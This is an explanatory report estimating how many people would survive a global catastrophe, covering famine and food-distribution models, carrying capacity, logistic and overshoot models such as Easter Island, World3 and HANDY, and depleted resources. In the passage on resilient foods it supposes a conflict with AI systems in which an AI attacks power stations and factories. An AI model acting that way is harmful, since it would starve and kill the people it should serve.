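Soybeans do well at first because they take nitrogen from the air, but their yields fall sharply when the machinery stops. The losses are greatest where farming is most industrial. Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75% of their yields, while African yields fall by about 26% on average, partly because many farmers there use few industrial inputs today.

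The real losses would probably be larger. Moersdorf and colleagues had no adequate global data on seeds, crop varieties or farmers' skills. Most corn comes from hybrid seed that farmers buy each year, and seed saved from a hybrid crop may do poorly. The model also overestimates yields where they are already low and implausibly predicts that rice would grow better without pesticides. More fundamentally, the method compares places that use few inputs now with places that use many, but an Iowa farmer whose tractor has just run out of diesel lacks the tools, animals and knowledge of someone who has always farmed with oxen. Earlier research cited in the study estimated a 60% loss, which would return yields to preindustrial levels.

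Losing half the harvest would still leave more than half the food people need, because the 2010 supply, after household waste, was about 1.2 times the survival minimum that Xia's team used. If the whole food supply fell by 35–48%, F would be about 62–78%, and a 60% loss would give about 48%. Feeding people grain that would have gone to livestock would raise these figures. In the first year, when yields fall by 15–37%, F would be between 75% and just over 100%, so in theory there might be almost enough food to keep everyone alive.

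That food might not reach them. The researchers assumed that some transport would continue, and they set aside the world's petrol for it. A city without electricity would still need a way to pump that fuel, mill grain, refrigerate food and pay for deliveries. Global food reserves last only about four to seven months, and much of that food is far from the people who would need it. After a grid failure, a low s could cause a famine well before a poor harvest does.

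### The case for fewer deaths

The models above mostly assume that people keep farming as they do now, with worse weather or fewer supplies. Researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that studies food supply after catastrophes, think people could do much better. They work on resilient foods, which *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* defines as food sources that could make up for severe global shortfalls in ordinary production. Candidates include seaweed, greenhouse crops, sugar made from wood, and protein from microbes that grow on natural gas or hydrogen. Some need little or no sunlight.

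Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, concluded that scaling up such foods and keeping global trade going might be enough to feed everyone after a catastrophe that blocked the sun. They studied the same 150 million tonnes of soot that leaves four-fifths of people without food in Xia's largest war, and compared outcomes with and without trade.

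Rivers's team used linear optimization, which finds the best allocation of resources within set limits, so their result is an estimate of what a well-coordinated world could achieve, not a forecast of what governments would do. A government might ban exports in the first week, and others might do the same because they no longer expected imports in return. Moersdorf's team warns that such a chain reaction could leave people hungry even when there is enough food in the world.

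The cooperation required goes well beyond trade. Somebody would have to convert paper mills to make sugar, build seaweed farms and supply the new factories with gas, steel and engineers while people were already going hungry. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which designs balanced diets for the same soot scenario, lists the state of industry, energy, trade and international relations as significant uncertainties. Xia's team thought it would be hard to make all the changes in time to affect food supplies in the second year, when most of the deaths in their model occur.

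There is also little direct field evidence. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* calls for pilot trials of growing food under simulated nuclear winter conditions, which would test whether crops and yields match the models.

The plans are most promising for a disaster that darkens the sky but leaves industry intact, such as a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war among other countries. They look much weaker after an attack that also disables the grid. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (2025) covers loss of both sunlight and infrastructure, but most of the solutions for lost sunlight need working factories. For grid failure, Moersdorf and colleagues suggest more traditional farming and simpler measures, such as extracting nutrients from leaves. A conflict with AI systems could plausibly cause both problems at once, and an AI still fighting would have good reason to attack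 the power stations and factories needed to make the new foods.

### Food and distribution in the running case

The illustrative case has enough food for 3.28 billion people (F = 40%), but because it is distributed unevenly, only half that many survive, or 1.64 billion (s = 50%). An F of 40% lies between the rough figures for Xia's largest nuclear war (27%) and for a return to preindustrial yields (48%). The 20% survival rate happens to be the same as in Xia's largest war, but in the illustrative case there is more food and it is shared less evenly.

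The table shows how many people survive the famine with other values, still assuming that 6.56 billion are alive when it begins.

| Food output (F) | s = 25% | s = 50% | s = 75% | s = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.41 billion | 0.82 billion | 1.23 billion | 1.64 billion |
| 40% | 0.82 billion | 1.64 billion | 2.46 billion | 3.28 billion |
| 60% | 1.23 billion | 2.46 billion | 3.69 billion | 4.92 billion |
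| 80% | 1.64 billion | 3.28 billion | 4.92 billion | 6.56 billion |
| 100% | 2.05 billion | 4.10 billion | 6.15 billion | 6.56 billion |

Because the formula multiplies F by s, doubling either one has the same effect until there is enough food for everyone still alive. In the illustrative case, perfect distribution would save 1.64 billion people, and so would doubling food output to 80%. The two inputs differ, however, in how uncertain they are and how much people could do about them.

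After a large nuclear war, F matters most. It could be anywhere from 27% to nearly normal depending on which side of the soot dispute is right, and even perfectly fair distribution couldn't feed 8 billion people on a quarter of the food they need. If the grid fails but sunlight is normal, s probably matters more. With F at 62–78%, between 5.1 and 6.4 billion people could survive if all the food reached them, but only about 2.5 to 3.2 billion if half of it did. Even with a normal harvest, about 2.5 billion of the people who lived through the attack would starve if s were 50% (bottom row).

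The table leaves out the effect of losing farmers, drivers and engineers in the first attack. If that loss lowered both F and s by a fifth, they would fall to 32% and 40%, and 1.05 billion people would survive instead of 1.64 billion. An attack that killed the same number of people but spared those workers would leave about 590 million more alive.

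## Estimating how many people can live without industry

In the illustrative case, 1.64 billion people are alive when the famine ends. That is about as many as in 1900, when the population was 1.6 or 1.7 billion, according to Joel Cohen's *Choosing Future Population* (2009). But people in 1900 had railways, steamships and steel ploughs to help feed them. If industry never returns, the land may not feed that many for long, and the population will keep falling toward the carrying capacity, K. The illustrative case sets K at 500 million, but published figures would support a K as low as about 10 million or as high as about 3 billion, depending on what land, tools and knowledge the survivors have left.

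### Why K is not a constant of nature

In 1679 the Dutch microscopist Antoni van Leeuwenhoek estimated that the Earth could support no more than 13.4 billion people. In *How many people can the Earth support?*, Cohen (2017) counts at least ninety estimates since then, ranging from less than 1 billion to more than a billion billion billion. These estimates have become more scattered over time, whereas measurements of a physical constant usually converge as methods improve. Cohen calls them "political numbers, not scientific numbers" in a remark quoted by Rockefeller University.

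One common method divides the most food the world could grow by the least food a person needs. Xia's famine model does a similar calculation for each country. Cohen objects that both numbers depend on human choices. Harvests depend on which crops farmers plant, whether they can borrow money and whether roads reach their fields. The minimum diet depends partly on what people will accept as food. In 2015–16, people ate 43% of the world's cereals directly, and another 36% went to animals.

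Cohen also rejects the assumption that food alone limits population, because populations often grow fastest in poor countries with the least food. This objection is weaker after a collapse, when hunger would be killing people directly. But a collapse would also change crops, credit, roads and diets all at once, which strengthens his point about choices.

The natural limits are also uncertain. N-IUSSP's *Can Earth support 4 billion people sustainably and well?* points out that nobody fully understands how the planet will respond to future shocks, so unexpected constraints may matter too.

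### Benchmarks from foraging to fertilizer

The lowest benchmark assumes that people live entirely by hunting, fishing and gathering. Rodriguez, in her study of whether collapse would lead to extinction, estimates that the Earth could sustain about 10 million foragers. She assumes they lack even stone axes and control of fire, which is harsher than any likely aftermath, since survivors could still find steel knives and lighters. *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution* gives an extrapolated estimate of about 4 million for the actual population before farming.

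A much higher figure comes from *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul*, which simulated the settlement of Sahul, the Ice Age landmass that joined Australia and New Guinea. The best-supported version of the model gave Sahul up to 6.5 million people, or about 0.55 per square kilometre. At that density, the world's roughly 130 million square kilometres of ice-free land would hold about 70 million foragers. However, the researchers had no direct evidence for the exact curve they used to estimate population from plant growth, and their total for Sahul is well above earlier reconstructions.

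Population density also varies widely among recent and present-day foragers. *Sustainable human population density in Western Europe* compared the population densities of 215 hunter-gatherer groups with plant growth in their territories. Twice the plant growth was associated with about 3.6 times as many people per square kilometre among groups that mainly gathered, and about 1.9 times as many among hunters. Plant growth explained less than half the variation for gatherers and for hunters alike, so a world total based on it can only be rough.

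Farming before industry, the next benchmark, supported roughly 500 million to 1 billion people. Cohen estimates that the world had 100–300 million people two thousand years ago and reached 1 billion between 1800 and 1830, when industry had barely spread beyond Britain. In the sixteenth century the population was around 500 million.

Disease or war may have kept a historical population below its carrying capacity. *Equilibrium dynamics of European pre-industrial populations* (Fanta, Šálek and colleagues, 2018) provides some of the best evidence that farming populations had a ceiling. The study compared the number of farms in 88 Bohemian villages before the Thirty Years War of 1618–48, just after it and in 1757. The war reduced Central Europe's population by 30–50%. The villages that lost the most farms grew fastest afterwards, and by 1757 villages were generally about their pre-war size, however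 many farms they had lost. Villages with more land and better soil tended to be larger, although the effect of soil was statistically weak once the researchers added other factors.

However, the records count farms, not people. Landlords who refilled empty holdings would have produced a similar pattern even if the land could have fed more people. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on a history blog, argues that major population crashes, such as the Black Death, had more to do with trade routes, crowded cities and new pathogens than with scarce food. If so, the population totals for 1500 or 1800 may understate how many people the farming of the time could have fed.

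They almost certainly understate how many people the same methods could support today, because people have cleared much more farmland since. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimates that each hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908, before factories made nitrogen fertilizer on any scale. At that density, today's roughly 1.5 billion hectares would support about 2.8 billion people. Rodriguez cites a similar upper figure of 3 billion for a mostly vegetarian population with advanced traditional farming. But the farmers of 1908 had railways and factory-made tools, and survivors without tractors would also have to grow feed for horses and oxen.

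A less stable climate could lower the figure. *Our hunter-gatherer future* (Gowdy, 2019) links the transformation of human life over the past 12,000 years to an unusually warm and stable climate. If a catastrophe ended this stability, many places might not match even preindustrial harvests.

The highest benchmark is the number of people who could live if only synthetic nitrogen fertilizer were lost. Factories use the Haber–Bosch process to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia for this fertilizer. Vaclav Smil estimated in *Detonator of the population explosion* that almost two-fifths of the world's people would not be alive without Haber–Bosch. Erisman et al. estimated that it fed 44% of people in 2000 and 48% in 2008.

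If these percentages still held, today's farms could feed between 4.3 and 4.9 billion people without synthetic nitrogen, but that is probably too high. The estimates by Erisman et al. imply that farming without it could have fed about 3.4 billion people in 2000 and 3.5 billion in 2008, an increase much smaller than the population growth in between. If that trend has continued, K is still near 3.5 billion and more than half of humanity now depends on synthetic nitrogen.

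Erisman et al. had to guess how farming would have developed without the extra nitrogen, and assumed that other improvements would have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000. Diet could also change the result, because a world that ate less meat could feed more people on the same nitrogen supply. In 2005 farms used about 100 million tonnes of Haber–Bosch nitrogen, but only 17 million tonnes of nitrogen reached people in food, partly because producing meat and milk is inefficient.

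| | Foraging | Farming before industry | Farming without synthetic nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | About 10 million | 500 million to 1 billion | 3.5 to 4.9 billion |
| Land | Wild land with enough game, fish and edible plants | Cleared fields, pasture and woodland for fuel | All of today's farmland, including irrigated fields |
| Animals | Wild animals | Oxen and horses for work and manure | Livestock for food, since tractors do the work |
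| Seeds | None | Seed saved from local crops | Modern varieties, often bought each year |
| Tools | Simple hand tools | Ploughs, carts, mills and metalworking | Tractors, pumps, pesticides and freight transport |
| Skills | Detailed knowledge of local plants and animals | Most people have farmed since childhood | Today's farmers, mechanics and engineers |

The right-hand column is for a world that has lost its ammonia plants but kept nearly everything else. It applies to a narrow attack on the chemical industry or its gas supply. In a general collapse, tractors and pumps would stop too, so the column's figures are at most an upper limit.

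The foraging column may be too optimistic for a different reason. In a discussion of Rodriguez's study, one commenter warned that billions of hungry people might eat the best wild plants and animals to extinction, leaving the last survivors with less wild food than their ancestors had.

### Half of humanity dead, with everything else intact

Rodriguez's first case begins with a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, that kills half of humanity and leaves about 4 billion survivors, but doesn't damage the climate, roads, buildings or power lines. She and most of the experts she interviewed doubt that this would make civilization collapse everywhere. A commenter on *Population After a Catastrophe*, a 2023 report, doubts that even the deaths of 90% of people would end industry everywhere, and notes that some AI catastrophes might leave more industry than before. Rodriguez assumes a worldwide collapse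 anyway, to see what would follow.

Rodriguez calculates that the supplies already in shops, warehouses and grain stores could at first support billions of people for several months to a year. She then expects violent competition until far fewer people are left, after which the remaining supplies last the survivors between one year and ten, or perhaps longer. She calls this the grace period, a term from *The Knowledge*, Lewis Dartnell's book on rebuilding civilization. During this period, people use books, leftover tools and the help of experienced neighbours to learn to farm, hunt and fish. When the supplies run out, a population of several tens of millions continues indefinitely.

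The length of the grace period depends on the number of people sharing the supplies:

Grace period = stored food ÷ people eating it

Stores that could feed 4 billion people for a year would last 400 million people ten years. The grace period in this scenario is therefore long because so many people die before it begins. Rodriguez calls her calculation very rough and says that it relies on particularly poor sources. It assumes that no food spoils before anyone eats it. Spoilage would shorten a ten-year grace period considerably, but the calculation also leaves out meat from farm animals, which would lengthen it.

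In Xia's model, everyone eats the stored food in the first year, so the 1.64 billion survivors in the illustrative case would have none left after the famine. The same 4 billion person-years of food would have lasted them about two and a half years, but counting it again would overestimate how many people survive. They might still have years' worth of other useful goods, such as knives, books, fishing rods and scrap metal.

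### Why tens of millions and not hundreds of millions

Rodriguez's estimates vary within her study. Her summary gives several tens of millions of long-term survivors. Later she writes that 10–100 million people would survive the violence. Foraging could then support up to 10 million people, and advanced farming as many as hundreds of millions. Reaching hundreds of millions would require either a less violent collapse or a long period of population growth. Elsewhere, she considers it possible that even a few billion people could learn to survive.

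The low figure is not due to a shortage of usable land. In this case the fields and the climate are undamaged, and she herself estimates that the carrying capacity for subsistence farmers is in the low billions.

Lack of skill explains part of the gap. Rodriguez takes several examples from Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, which describes European explorers who died in places where local people were thriving. The Franklin expedition, with more than 100 men, became stranded in the Arctic and slowly died without the Inuit's hunting methods. The Inuit knew how to find seals' breathing holes and which sea ice was old enough to have lost most of its salt and be melted for drinking water. In Australia, members of the Burke and Wills expedition were harmed by eating nardoo, a desert plant that gradually depletes the body of vitamin B1 unless people prepare it correctly. The Narváez expedition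 suffered a similar fate in Florida, where food was much more plentiful than in the Arctic.

These men were fit, trained and well supplied, so their deaths suggest that office workers would struggle to live off the land. Rodriguez replies that survivors would have written instructions. She looked in the *SAS Survival Handbook* for the knowledge the explorers had lacked and found almost all of it, or a close substitute. However, using a technique while hungry is much harder than reading about it. The explorers' experience is most relevant to people who leave a city for unfamiliar country and least to farmers who stay on their own land.

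Rodriguez estimates that 1–2 billion people live by subsistence farming and expects at least 10% of them to have the knowledge and supplies to carry on. If half of them died in the catastrophe, 50–100 million people could still feed themselves. She also suggests that perhaps 5–25% of the other 3–3.5 billion survivors, or 150–875 million people, could meet their basic needs while learning. Together, the two groups would total roughly 225–925 million people, which is close to the preindustrial farming benchmark and far above several tens of millions.

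Most of the remaining gap comes from conflict. Rodriguez expects armed groups to seize supplies and kill their competitors or let them starve until the survivors can all expect to have enough. She bases her estimate of where the fighting stops partly on how many hunter-gatherers the land could support. The low figure therefore partly assumes that survivors will forage, even though they are supposed to become farmers. If they expected a decent harvest, they would have less reason to fight, and the violence might end with hundreds of millions still alive.

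There is little evidence on violence. Rodriguez cites research showing that people usually cooperate after disasters, but argues that survivors of a global collapse would behave differently because they could not expect outside help. That is plausible, but no recorded disaster can test it. She says she spent only one or two hours on this part of the question.

One commenter strongly disagreed with her figure of 10–100 million and argued that preindustrial European farming was a better benchmark than foraging. The commenter said survivors would have potatoes, improved crop varieties, knowledge of crop rotation and huge amounts of scrap metal for tools, and that half the population could concentrate on the best half of the farmland. The commenter added that food output per person had not broken down after the Black Death, and that a billion cattle would be an enormous reserve of meat.

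Another commenter replied that frightened workers might stay at home and let industry fail, and that it would then be hard to make enough hand tools, carts and wells. Modern crops might do worse than traditional ones without fertilizer and pesticides. If fear of disease stopped people cooperating in groups larger than about 100, they might be able to do little more than hunt and gather.

Distribution and timing could decide between these outcomes. People can eat an ox this winter or keep it to pull a plough next spring, and they face the same choice with grain they could save as seed. People in a hungry district who eat their oxen and seed grain may have no harvest the next year, even though their land could feed everyone. A district with more food than it needs may have no safe way to send animals or seed to its neighbours.

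For the first case, hundreds of millions therefore seems a better estimate of how many people the land and available skills could support. Tens of millions is a reasonable guess if the transition goes very badly. In Rodriguez's more severe cases, which begin with 90% and 99.99% of people dead, the outcome depends more on whether small groups can survive over time.

### The logistic model

The standard equation for a population moving toward its carrying capacity is the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced in the nineteenth century:

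dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The left side is the change in the population N per year, and r is its growth rate when land is plentiful. The term in brackets is positive below K, zero at K and negative above it. Starting from the famine survivors, N2, the population after t years is:

N(t) = K ÷ [1 + (K/N2 − 1)e^(−rt)]

Researchers use equations like this to model societies without industry. *Large Scale Anthropogenic Reduction of Forest Cover in Last Glacial Maximum Europe* simulated Ice Age hunter-gatherers with a model in which K depended on plant growth and tree cover. *Climate change and the population collapse during the “Great Famine”* used a related model, in which K varied with the long-term average temperature, and found that it described the population of preindustrial Europe quite well.

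The table applies the logistic equation to the illustrative case, with r set at 3% a year. That is fast for humans, whose population was growing by about 1.2% a year in 2017, according to Cohen.

| Years after the famine | K = 500 million | K = 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 billion | 1.64 billion |
| 1 | 1.54 billion | 845 million |
| 10 | 1.03 billion | 177 million |
| 25 | 744 million | 92 million |
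| 50 | 592 million | 64 million |
| 100 | 518 million | 53 million |

If K is 50 million, the population falls below the near-extinction threshold of 410 million a little over three years after the famine. If K is 400 million, about 620 million people would still be alive after 25 years, so the population would not fall below the threshold by the deadline.

These declines are too gentle, however. In the middle column, the land can feed 500 million people, yet more than twice that number are alive after ten years. The others would have to live on stored food. Adding up the people above K over all the years gives the amount they would need:

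Stored food needed = (K/r) × ln(N2/K)

This comes to about 20 billion person-years of food for a K of 500 million, and about 6 billion for a K of 50 million. Rodriguez's estimate implies stores of at most about 4 billion person-years, even before the famine. Without some other source of food, the population would fall to K much sooner than the table shows.

Part of the problem is that r sets the speed of both growth and decline. People can starve in weeks, but a population takes decades to double. An analyst could use a higher r above K than below it, or apply the famine formula again when the stores run out. Either change would leave the final population the same but could affect whether a scenario counts as near extinction.

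The equation also treats K as fixed. *The Invisible Cliff* criticizes this in models of farming societies and argues that K should depend on the population and its environment. Fanta and colleagues defend the concept of carrying capacity for preindustrial villages, but warn that it becomes problematic when K changes about as fast as the population does. K would probably change that fast in a collapse, since stocks would shrink as people used them while survivors learned new skills. The equation ignores age as well, so it misses that a population that had lost most of its young adults would recover more slowly than one of the same size that had lost mainly its elderly.

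It also does not distinguish between a K of 50 million that reflects poor land and one that reflects poor skills. Damaged soil or a colder climate might hold the population near 50 million for centuries. But if the land could feed 500 million and people lacked only knowledge, tools and peace, K would rise as they learned to farm and trade, and the population would bottom out near 50 million and then grow. If K had already returned to 500 million, the population would grow from 50 million to 250 million in about 73 years at the same r of 3%, or about 220 years at 1%.

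Even that recovery depends on people having larger families once there is enough food. *Population After a Catastrophe* argues that modern preferences for small families would largely persist after the disaster, so the population might level off well below the number the land could feed.

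## Modelling resource depletion and overshoot

People can also lower their carrying capacity, K, by living beyond it. If the 1.64 billion famine survivors in the illustrative case felled the woodland, ate the breeding animals and exhausted the soil, the land could no longer feed 500 million people. A fall of only 18%, from 500 million to 410 million, would bring K to the threshold for near extinction. Modellers capture this by giving the resource its own equation, so that the population and its food supply change together.

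### People and forest on Easter Island

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, lies more than 3,000 kilometres off the coast of Chile. It had roughly 3,000 people and no forest when Dutch ships arrived in 1722, along with enormous statues that so small a population seemed unable to have moved. Brander and Taylor (1998), in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, took up what was then the standard explanation: settlers found a great palm forest, multiplied to about 10,000, destroyed the forest and then died back. With some constants grouped together, their model is:

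dS/dt = rS(1 − S/Smax) − hLS

dL/dt = L(fhS − m)

S is the stock of forest and soil, and L is the number of people. The stock regrows at rate r up to a maximum of Smax, and people harvest hLS of it. Without a harvest, the population would shrink at rate m, and f measures how much a bigger harvest raises births or lowers deaths.

Brander and Taylor started with 40 settlers, a full resource stock of 12,000 units and regrowth of 4% per decade. The simulated population reached about 10,000 after some 900 years, then fell 62% to about 3,800 by 1722. Setting both equations to zero gives the population the island could have supported indefinitely, about 4,800, or roughly half the peak.

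In Brander and Taylor's model, the speed of regrowth determines whether the population crashes. When they raised the regrowth rate, r, to 35% per decade and changed nothing else, the population peaked at 42,245 and settled at 41,927, a fall of less than 1%. They argued that this could explain why other large Polynesian islands did not crash as Easter Island did. Easter Island's palm took 40 to 60 years to bear fruit, while the coconut palms common elsewhere took seven to ten. They called their conversion of these times into growth rates very rough.

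With these values, any island whose full stock is below 6,250 units eventually loses all its people. Brander and Taylor suggested this could explain why twelve Polynesian islands that once had settlers were empty when Europeans found them. All but one of these islands had relatively small carrying capacities.

The crash on Easter Island probably never happened, which is a problem for the model. Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026) write in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* that recent research has disproved the supposed decline. In a study published in 2024, geneticists looked in islanders' ancient DNA for the loss of diversity that a crash should have caused, and found no sign of it before European contact. Other researchers mapped the island's old rock gardens that year and found much less farmed land than earlier estimates had assumed, too little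 to have fed a very large population.

The collapse that observers did record came later. Brander and Taylor note that Easter Island's population fell 96%, from about 3,000 in 1862 to 111 in 1877, after slave raids from Peru and a smallpox epidemic.

The equations still show that a slow-growing resource can produce overshoot. But Brander and Taylor chose plausible parameter values and got a close match to a crash that seems not to have occurred, so a close match is weak evidence that this kind of model is right.

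### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

The World3 model applies similar reasoning to the whole planet. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it for *The Limits to Growth*, their 1972 report to the Club of Rome. It links population, industrial capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two feedbacks drive growth. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later, and more factories produce more of the goods needed to build further factories. Limited farmland and resources hold growth back, but only after delays.

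In the report's "standard run", resources run short and industrial output falls. Farms then receive less investment, food becomes scarce and death rates rise. With twice the initial resources, pollution causes the collapse instead. Very broad use of better technology postpones the steep declines until near 2100. Society avoids overshoot only in a scenario where it stabilizes population, industrial production and resource use.

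In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) fitted a later version of World3 to data from the past 50 years. A program repeatedly varied 35 of the model's parameters and kept the values that reduced the error, which lowered the average error by 18%. The fitted model starts with 30% more resources than the standard run, but resource depletion still causes a collapse that begins between 2024 and 2030.

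This is less alarming than it sounds. Nobody knows the total stock of non-renewable resources, so Nebel's team used fossil fuel consumption as a stand-in. The new version fits those figures slightly worse than the standard run does, and it also fits the food data worse. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, had already warned that the available data cannot easily test World3's assumptions about resources and pollution. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, found that two other scenarios matched the data best, and only one of them has a collapse pattern. Every scenario begins with decades of growth, so data from those years reveal little about which decline, if any, will follow.

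World3 also offers no usable estimate of survivors. Nebel and colleagues warn that the model's relationships hold only while the curves are rising, because a collapse would reorganize the economy and society. The size of the fall after the peak is therefore the least reliable part of the graph.

### HANDY and inequality

Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, added inequality and stored wealth to a model much like Brander and Taylor's. Commoners work, while elites consume but do not produce. Two of the four equations track the numbers in each class. The others track nature, y, and stored wealth, w:

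dy/dt = γy(λ − y) − δxy

dw/dt = δxy − consumption

Here x is the number of commoners, λ is nature's full capacity, γ sets how fast it regrows and δ is the rate at which each commoner depletes it. When wealth runs low, commoners go hungry and their death rate rises from 1% a year to as much as 7%. Elites go hungry later because they have larger shares.

The depletion rate determines the outcome in a society without elites. Motesharrei's team ran the model at the rate that supports the most people and at three higher rates. The values in the middle column come from their formula for carrying capacity.

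| Depletion rate (optimum = 1) | Carrying capacity (share of maximum) | What happens to the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Rises smoothly to carrying capacity |
| 2.5 | 64% | Overshoots, oscillates and settles |
| 4 | 44% | Falls almost to zero, recovers and falls again, indefinitely |
| 5.5 | 33% | Falls to zero and never recovers |

The permanent collapse in the bottom row may be partly due to the simulation's one-year steps. In the equation, workers take less as nature shrinks, so nature can become extremely small but never reach exactly zero.

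Inequality can cause a collapse even when nature could feed everyone. If the elite grows and takes too much, commoners starve, production stops and the elite starves after them. Milder inequality reduces the largest population that could last. If there is one member of the elite for every ten commoners, and each elite member consumes ten times as much as a commoner, those 11 people use the food of 20. The largest lasting population is then 45% smaller than in an equal society, if the unequal society can reach a balance at all. In the survivor chain, this resembles a low s, the share of food that reaches survivors, except that it persists for generations.

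Later work suggests that neither kind of collapse is inevitable. Akhavan and Yorke, in *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies* (2019), re-examined when populations in HANDY die out. Badoual and colleagues report that, in this study, letting some of the elite become commoners again sometimes prevented collapse.

*Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability* (2024) added random shocks to HANDY. According to Badoual's team, the study found that small shocks did not radically change the outcome and argued that large ones are rare. This offers little reassurance about an AI catastrophe, since a war that kills a fifth of humanity would be a large shock.

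### How a delay turns a decline into a crash

In the HANDY model, stored wealth lets a population keep growing after natural resources have begun to decline. This delay is dangerous. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people in an isolated valley live off 6,000 cattle. Each year the herd grows by 10%, and then each person eats one animal. In the first year the herd gains 600 animals and loses 1,000, so it shrinks to 5,600.

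If departures and smaller families reduce the population by 10% a year until the herd stops shrinking, the result depends on when the decline begins.

| Year | Starts in year 2 | Starts two years later | Starts five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 729 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 478 | 590 | 810 |
| 12 | 387 | 387 | 531, with food for 113 |
| 13 | 387 | 349 | 0 |
| 21 | 387 | 150 | 0 |

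The land, the herd's growth rate and the pace of adjustment are the same in every column. A two-year delay reduces the final population from 387 to 150, and a five-year delay empties the valley. In year 11, the last before the food runs out, the valley with the five-year delay still has the most people, 590 compared with 387 in the valley that adjusted promptly, so a census that year would make it look the healthiest.

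Whether the valley survives depends on the size of the herd when the decline starts. The people still to be fed will need 900 animals in the next year, 810 in the year after and so on. Allowing for the herd's growth, the number of animals required at the start is:

900/1.1 + 810/1.1² + 729/1.1³ + … = 4,500

The herd has 4,676 animals after three years at full consumption and 4,144 after four. After some point in the fourth year, a gradual decline is possible only if people cut consumption by more than 10% a year.

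Real people would probably eat less, plant crops or raid their neighbours when food ran short, and shortages are hard to miss without stored food. The World3 model originally included a two-year delay before people perceive a food shortage, but Nebel and colleagues found that a delay of about seven months fitted their data better. Soil loss and falling groundwater are easier to overlook. Brander and Taylor calculated that deforestation on their simulated Easter Island would have removed no more than 5% of the forest in a typical lifetime, even at its fastest.

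### Objections to the models

The valley's people follow one rule until they starve, and critics say that larger models similarly ignore how people adapt to scarcity. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it, search for more or invent a replacement. *System Dynamics Implementation of an Extended Brander and Taylor-like Easter Island Model* objects that such models usually fix in advance how easily man-made capital can replace natural resources. Dalton, Coats and Taylor, in *Economics and the Easter Island Metaphor*, describe how economists have tried to add conflict, institutions and technological change, any of which might soften the cycle or make it worse. Brander and Taylor conceded that leaving out technological progress would be a serious omission in a model of the modern world.

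Defenders of World3 reply that its scenarios were meant to explore how a system with growth, limits and delays can behave, not to forecast, and that overshoot kept appearing under many different assumptions. This fairly answers critics who treat the standard run as a prediction with specific dates. It also means that the curve should not be used to estimate how many people would survive.

Behaviour makes a large difference when modellers let it change. Badoual and colleagues let extraction, consumption and environmental damage vary in their version of HANDY. Permanent damage to nature always led to population collapse, but late changes in behaviour often prevented extinction. A society could survive in the long run if nature recovered, even after a delay. A larger initial stock of non-renewable resources raised the peak population and postponed the collapse, but did not prevent it while people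 consumed more than renewable resources could provide.

The objection about substitution is weaker after a catastrophe. A global economy can replace one metal with another or ship grain from a different continent, but a hungry district without trade has far fewer options. Simple models may therefore describe survivors better than they describe the present world.

### Ecological breakdown as a cause of collapse

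Environmental damage could also start a collapse or deepen one that began with an attack. Motesharrei and colleagues cite research on Neolithic Europe that found population declines of 30–60% in most regions after farming arrived. In 19 of 23 cases, the evidence suggested causes within the societies themselves rather than climate or disease. These declines are much smaller than the 94% fall in the illustrative case.

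Societies have also survived one drought and broken down in another of similar severity. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, gives the example of Caracol, a Maya city that showed little sign of trouble during one drought but entered a lasting crisis during another, when it was already suffering from war and inequality. He argues that no single hazard is likely to cause human extinction directly, and that nobody yet knows whether ecological breakdown could lead to it through a chain of other disasters.

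The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000, and his fellow philosopher William MacAskill finds it hard to see how even extreme warming could lead directly to civilizational collapse. Kemp objects that they mainly ask whether the planet would become uninhabitable or farming impossible, when society could fail long before either happened. This is a good objection to their confidence, but it doesn't establish that the probability is higher.

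In one scenario Kemp imagines, governments cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and a nuclear war then disables the system. A few billion people survive the nuclear winter, but the world then warms by 4.5°C within decades. An analyst who assumed that K would recover once the soot cleared would badly overestimate the number of long-term survivors.

### Would used-up fuels and ores hold survivors back?

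Survivors would also have fewer easily mined resources than earlier generations did. Lewis Dartnell, in his writing on how to rebuild civilization, and MacAskill have both raised the concern that people have already burned much of the most accessible coal and oil. MacAskill treats this as a reason to leave the remaining coal in the ground. The illustrative K of 500 million assumes no industry, so a lack of coal would not lower it directly, but it could stop K from rising again.

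Modern machines can reach deep or remote deposits that people with picks and hand pumps cannot, but extracting the fuel also takes energy. If a fuel yields R units of energy for each unit used to extract it, the share left for everything else is 1 − 1/R, which is 95% when R is 20 but only 50% when R is 2. In Kemp's scenario, survivors who try to rebuild industry find that the remaining fossil fuels are too difficult to extract for large-scale use.

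Metals are different because using them doesn't destroy them. Steel, copper and aluminium would remain in buildings, vehicles and cables, already refined and mostly above ground. If 500 million of 8.2 billion people survived, each would have the metal that about 16 people have now, minus whatever had rusted or was out of reach. Depleted ores would hardly limit the production of simple tools and machinery for a long time, but specialized alloys and electronics would be much harder to reuse.

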